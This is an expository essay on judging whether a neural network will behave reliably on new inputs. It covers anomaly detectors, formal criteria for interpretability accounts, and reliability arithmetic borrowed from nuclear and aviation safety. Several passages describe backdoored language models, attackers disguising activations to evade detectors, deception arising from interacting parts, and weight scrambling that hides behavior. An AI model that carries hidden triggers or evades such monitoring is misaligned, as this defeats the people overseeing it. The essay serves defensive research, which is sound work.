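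The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) illustrates it with a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.) Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there. If a thief is going to swap in a perfect-looking fake, the model predicts the same picture, but for a different reason. An explanation of why the picture normally stays the same could distinguish the two cases, because it relies on the diamond staying where it is, which is false during the theft.

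ARC wants to detect when a model handles an input in an unusual way, even if the input looks ordinary. A strange-looking input should pass if the model handles it in the usual way. This is the right distinction for out-of-distribution inputs, since all of them look unusual in some respect.

ARC expects judging a given input to be "radically easier" than finding a hidden behavior in a model before anyone has triggered it, because the detector can see the suspicious input. But the plan requires defining what an explanation is, finding one, and checking whether a particular output is "because of" it. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies finding the explanations as the main technical risk. In a more recent post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher says that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the work has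 mostly been set aside for now.

### How well anomaly detectors work

Other researchers have built detectors without any formal explanation. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned two models with seven to eight billion weights to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. They gave their detectors only easy questions with four of the "correct" names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the faulty answers to hard questions with new names.

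One of the simplest detectors records the average activations μ on the trusted questions and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. It then scores a new input with activations a by

d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

For activations that vary independently, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score if the trusted values typically vary by 1, but only 0.25 if they typically vary by 10. Computing the score doesn't require knowing what any activation means. The table gives AUC-ROC for three of the tasks, both averaged over all the detectors and for the best detector.

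| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Llama had learned to treat the two groups of names differently on all three tasks, so there was a difference to detect. The "best" columns also overstate how well a detector would do in practice, because a developer would have to choose one before seeing its results. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful in low-stakes settings. Using readable features made almost no difference. On Llama, a detector that counted unfamiliar sparse autoencoder features ranked the test cases much as the simple distance did, with a correlation of 0.99 between their scores across datasets and layers.

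Detectors on Mistral mostly did better in an easier version of the experiment, where every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", probably because they reacted to the name itself. A detector that reacts to harmless novelty will reject many unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activations, which an attacker can disguise. They make many copies of a model with slightly different weights. For each copy, they measure the loss on some trusted examples and on the new input, using the original model's own answer as the correct one. If the new answer depends on the same weights as the trusted ones, the losses rise and fall together. The score for an input x is therefore

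average over trusted examples z of corr[loss on z, loss on x]

where the correlation is taken across the copies. Suppose that four copies have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted example. An answer with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it and looks normal. An answer with losses of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0 and looks anomalous.

They tested this mainly on backdoors, which are behaviors that someone has planted in a model and that a trigger switches on. In language models, the AUC-ROC was consistently 0.98 or higher across several kinds of backdoor, even when attackers had disguised the activations. Planted behaviors may be unusually easy to catch this way. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, so Keenan and colleagues argue that it tends to rely on weights that normal answers hardly depend on. A fault that arises in ordinary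 training need not rely on such weights. In preliminary tests the method also flagged out-of-distribution images. This is useful as a warning, but if a method flags most unfamiliar inputs, a user can't rely on it to decide which of them to trust.

Even a perfect detector of anomalous mechanisms would miss errors made by the usual mechanism. The one-layer addition network of Quirke and Barez gets 445 + 555 wrong by following its usual procedure, which can't carry a 1 through two columns that each sum to 9. So a user who learns that the usual mechanism produced an answer also needs some reason to think that the mechanism works on inputs like that one.

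### A failure rate in a new population

An account supports a claim about a failure rate if researchers know, for the new population, the share a of inputs on which the procedure it describes gives wrong answers and the share ε on which the network departs from that procedure. The failure rate is then at most a + ε.

Suppose a shop uses the one-layer addition network to add prices, many of which end in 99, and 30% of the sums have a carry followed by two 9s. The procedure fails on all of these. If the network departs from the procedure on at most 2% of the shop's sums, it fails on between 28% and 32% of them, even though it is 99% accurate on random sums. The 2% limit has to hold for the shop's sums. If researchers measured departures only on random sums, the rate could grow as much as any failure rate can when the mix of inputs changes.

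Researchers who can run the new inputs can estimate ε without knowing any correct answers, because they only compare the network with the account. Palumbo and colleagues propose formal criteria for doing this at every stage of the computation. They divide the network into stages t₁, …, tₙ and the account into matching stages h₁, …, hₙ. A function αᵢ translates the activations after stage i into the account's symbols, and γᵢ translates symbols back into activations. Write t(1..i) for the first i stages of the network run in order, and likewise for h. For every stage i, each of these equations has to hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs x from a stated distribution:

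1. Run both from the start, and their states after stage i match: αᵢ(t(1..i)(x)) = h(1..i)(x).
2. Give the account's stage i the network's own previous state, and the results still match: αᵢ(t(1..i)(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(t(1..i−1)(x))).
3. Replace the network's first i stages with the account's, and the final answer stays the same: t(x) = t(i+1..n)(γᵢ(h(1..i)(x))).
4. Replace only stage i, and the final answer stays the same: t(x) = t(i+1..n)(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(t(1..i−1)(x))))).

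Passing the checks on single stages doesn't guarantee passing the checks on whole runs, because errors compound from one stage to the next.

Checking internal states as well as answers mattered for the satisfiability network. Palumbo and colleagues had two descriptions of 34 important neurons. In the simple one, a neuron is active if any of a set of true-and-false choices satisfies the formula. The other used decision trees, which allow more complicated conditions. The simple description got the neurons' state wrong on up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18% for the decision trees. Yet when the researchers put each description into the network, the simple one changed the final answer on at most 0.3% of formulas and the decision trees on 1.3%. A check of the answers alone would have favored the worse description of the neurons. That may not matter for estimating a failure rate on similar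 formulas, but on a new kind of formula the network could behave differently from the simple description where that description gets the neurons wrong.

A value of ε also depends on how finely researchers compare states. Palumbo and colleagues applied the criteria to an earlier account of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. When they treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on later stages, the account matched perfectly. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, one stage never matched.

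These criteria are most useful for claims about a failure rate, provided that the stated distribution is the new population. They can also help with claims about a named change if the distribution includes inputs with that change. For a claim about a single answer, researchers could check whether the equations hold on that input, which would show whether the usual mechanism is at work. The criteria do little to support a claim that a behavior is absent, since any ε above zero allows for the behavior, and even ε = 0 on every sampled input does not rule out a dormant mechanism. Palumbo and colleagues regard the criteria as necessary but perhaps not sufficient for a valid account.

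If researchers can't bound the unexplained part of a network, they can try to model it, as ARC does with its mechanistic estimates. These estimates also need a description of the new inputs, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts ordinary sampling for that. Nobody can deduce how often people ask for homework help, and sampling is less likely to mislead here because the world, unlike a trained model, hasn't been optimized to look good to its observers.

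### A behavior that never occurs

Researchers can't establish that a behavior is absent by checking each part of the network separately. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the example of someone who reasons that a single neuron can't be deceptive, examines the neurons one at a time, and concludes that the model isn't deceptive. Deception would come from how the parts work together. Checking combinations of parts in a network with only 1,000 of them would mean examining about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three.

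Occasionally this demand is easy to meet, because everything the network does has to pass through one place. A network that can output only digits can't write an insult, and we can show this without knowing how it chooses the digits. A language model's harmful answers use the same words as its harmless ones, so the limits on its output don't rule them out. Researchers would have to find a narrow point inside the network and show that the behavior can't bypass it.

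In the worst case, even unlimited access to the weights might not help. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from running it. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, reading them would reveal nothing that tests couldn't. The same ARC post therefore proposes recording structure as training adds it to the network. Ordinary training isn't designed to scramble weights, so this may be a problem mainly when somebody wants to hide a behavior.

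Researchers can also narrow the claim. Hadad and colleagues' verifier can rule out large departures from an account, but only on images close to ones the researchers already have.

### Adding a test record to an account

Test records and partial accounts are both weak evidence about new inputs, but engineers of safety-critical systems have a way to combine such different kinds of evidence. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) begins with the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody would claim it has no faults, and assessors required only that it fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is simple enough that it might have no design faults at all.

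Littlewood and Rushby call software perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long people use it. Since assessors can't be sure that a system is perfect, they assign a probability to it. A system can fail only if it is imperfect, so

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

To apply this to a network, suppose someone is 90% confident that an account holds on a new kind of input and rules out failure there. If the account doesn't hold, they think the network has a 50% chance of failing on such an input. The overall probability of failure is then

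0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%

The account doesn't need to be certain to be useful, since without it the estimate would have been 50%.

Testing can lower the 5% further. If the network succeeds on five of the new inputs in a row, the 10% doubt about the account falls to about 0.35%, because a network that failed half the time would be unlikely to pass all five. But if a wrong account would mean failure on only one input in a million, passing the tests would barely lower the doubt. Confidence that the network has no rare faults therefore has to come mostly from the account.

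The account also helps predict reliability over long use. Based on 3,000 clean tests alone, the next million runs had only a 0.3% chance of all being clean. Someone who is 90% sure that the model can't fail on these inputs can put that chance at 90% or more. Littlewood and Rushby cite a similar result, that as failure-free use accumulates, assessors should increasingly attribute it to perfection instead of to a very low failure rate.

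With two systems, as at Sizewell B, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most the chance that the main system fails times the chance that the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup is imperfect depends on all demands together, so learning that the main system failed on a hard one doesn't make imperfection more likely. The two systems' failure probabilities can't be multiplied in this way, because both may fail on the same hard demands. If both fail on the same one demand in 1,000 and on no others, the pair fails once in 1,000 demands, but multiplying would give one in a million.

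### What could justify the 90%

For conventional software, Littlewood and Rushby would base the probability of perfection on a formal specification of the critical requirements, a proof that the software meets it, and testing without failures. They suggest that assessors could credibly put the probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 for a simple channel with this support. A 10% doubt about an interpretability account is larger, but it may still be too low, because a language model isn't simple and nobody has written a specification for it.

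Another possibility is to count successes among comparable cases. In *Reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby suggests imagining all the software that similar engineering processes might have produced for the same problem, and taking the probability of perfection to be the share that is perfect. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. The nearest equivalent for a network would be the share of similar accounts that still held when researchers tested them on new kinds of input.

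The few such records that exist don't support 90%. In the study by Rai and colleagues, circuits passed 63% of tests on other versions of the same task. Using 63% as the chance that an account holds, and keeping the other assumptions, gives a failure probability of 0.37 × 0.5 = 18.5%. The true probability might be higher, because matching the network on a new version of a task doesn't show that the network's answers there are right. It might also be lower, because the study was strict about what counted as a pass, and a carefully checked account might do better than the average automatically found circuit.

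The model's own past success supports the 90% only for the conditions in which it occurred. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues revise the probability of perfection as failure-free operation accumulates, but they define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment.

Littlewood and Rushby say that if a test reveals a failure in a channel that was supposed to be perfect, the claim of perfection is refuted and engineers have to replace the channel. Similarly, if a network failed even once on new inputs in a way the account was supposed to rule out, the 90% probability would fall to zero.

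### When both kinds of evidence share a blind spot

Multiplying probabilities assumes that doubts about one kind of evidence are independent of doubts about the other. Littlewood and Rushby argue that two channels in an engineered system mainly violate this when they share something at a higher level, such as a misunderstanding of the requirements. They set aside a probability C for such common causes and assume the worst, that the system then certainly fails:

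P(failure) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A is the main system's failure probability and P_B is the backup's probability of imperfection. With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If engineers improve both channels until P_A and P_B are 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the bound falls only to about 10⁻⁵, because C, the doubt about common causes, makes up nearly all of it.

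For example, in 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one the system had rated healthier couldn't send its commands to the pumps. A separate device detected the low level, but the warning system ignored its signal unless both computers had failed. The backup was useless because it relied on the same mistaken idea of what counts as a healthy computer.

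An account and a test record can share a blind spot if researchers build both from the same data. Suppose that the account has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that tests on similar inputs suggest a 5% failure rate if it is. Multiplying gives 0.5%. If there is also a 10% chance that the new inputs differ in some way that neither the account nor the tests cover, and the network fails whenever they do, the total is

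0.1 + 0.9 × 0.005 ≈ 10.5%

Even a perfect account of the familiar inputs would lower this only to 10%.

Wang and colleagues built both from the same 15 templates, and neither contained a sign of trouble with "the keys". But the overlap was only partial, because the passages that repeat both names could be identified from the account.

Assessors who can't show that two doubts are independent can use a weaker rule, which Littlewood and Rushby summarize as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident that the main system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the backup's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000, they can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. The 15% doubt remains no matter how low the claimed failure rate is. For a network, researchers can reduce the doubt that the two claims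 share by asking people who haven't seen the account, or the data behind it, to write the test inputs.
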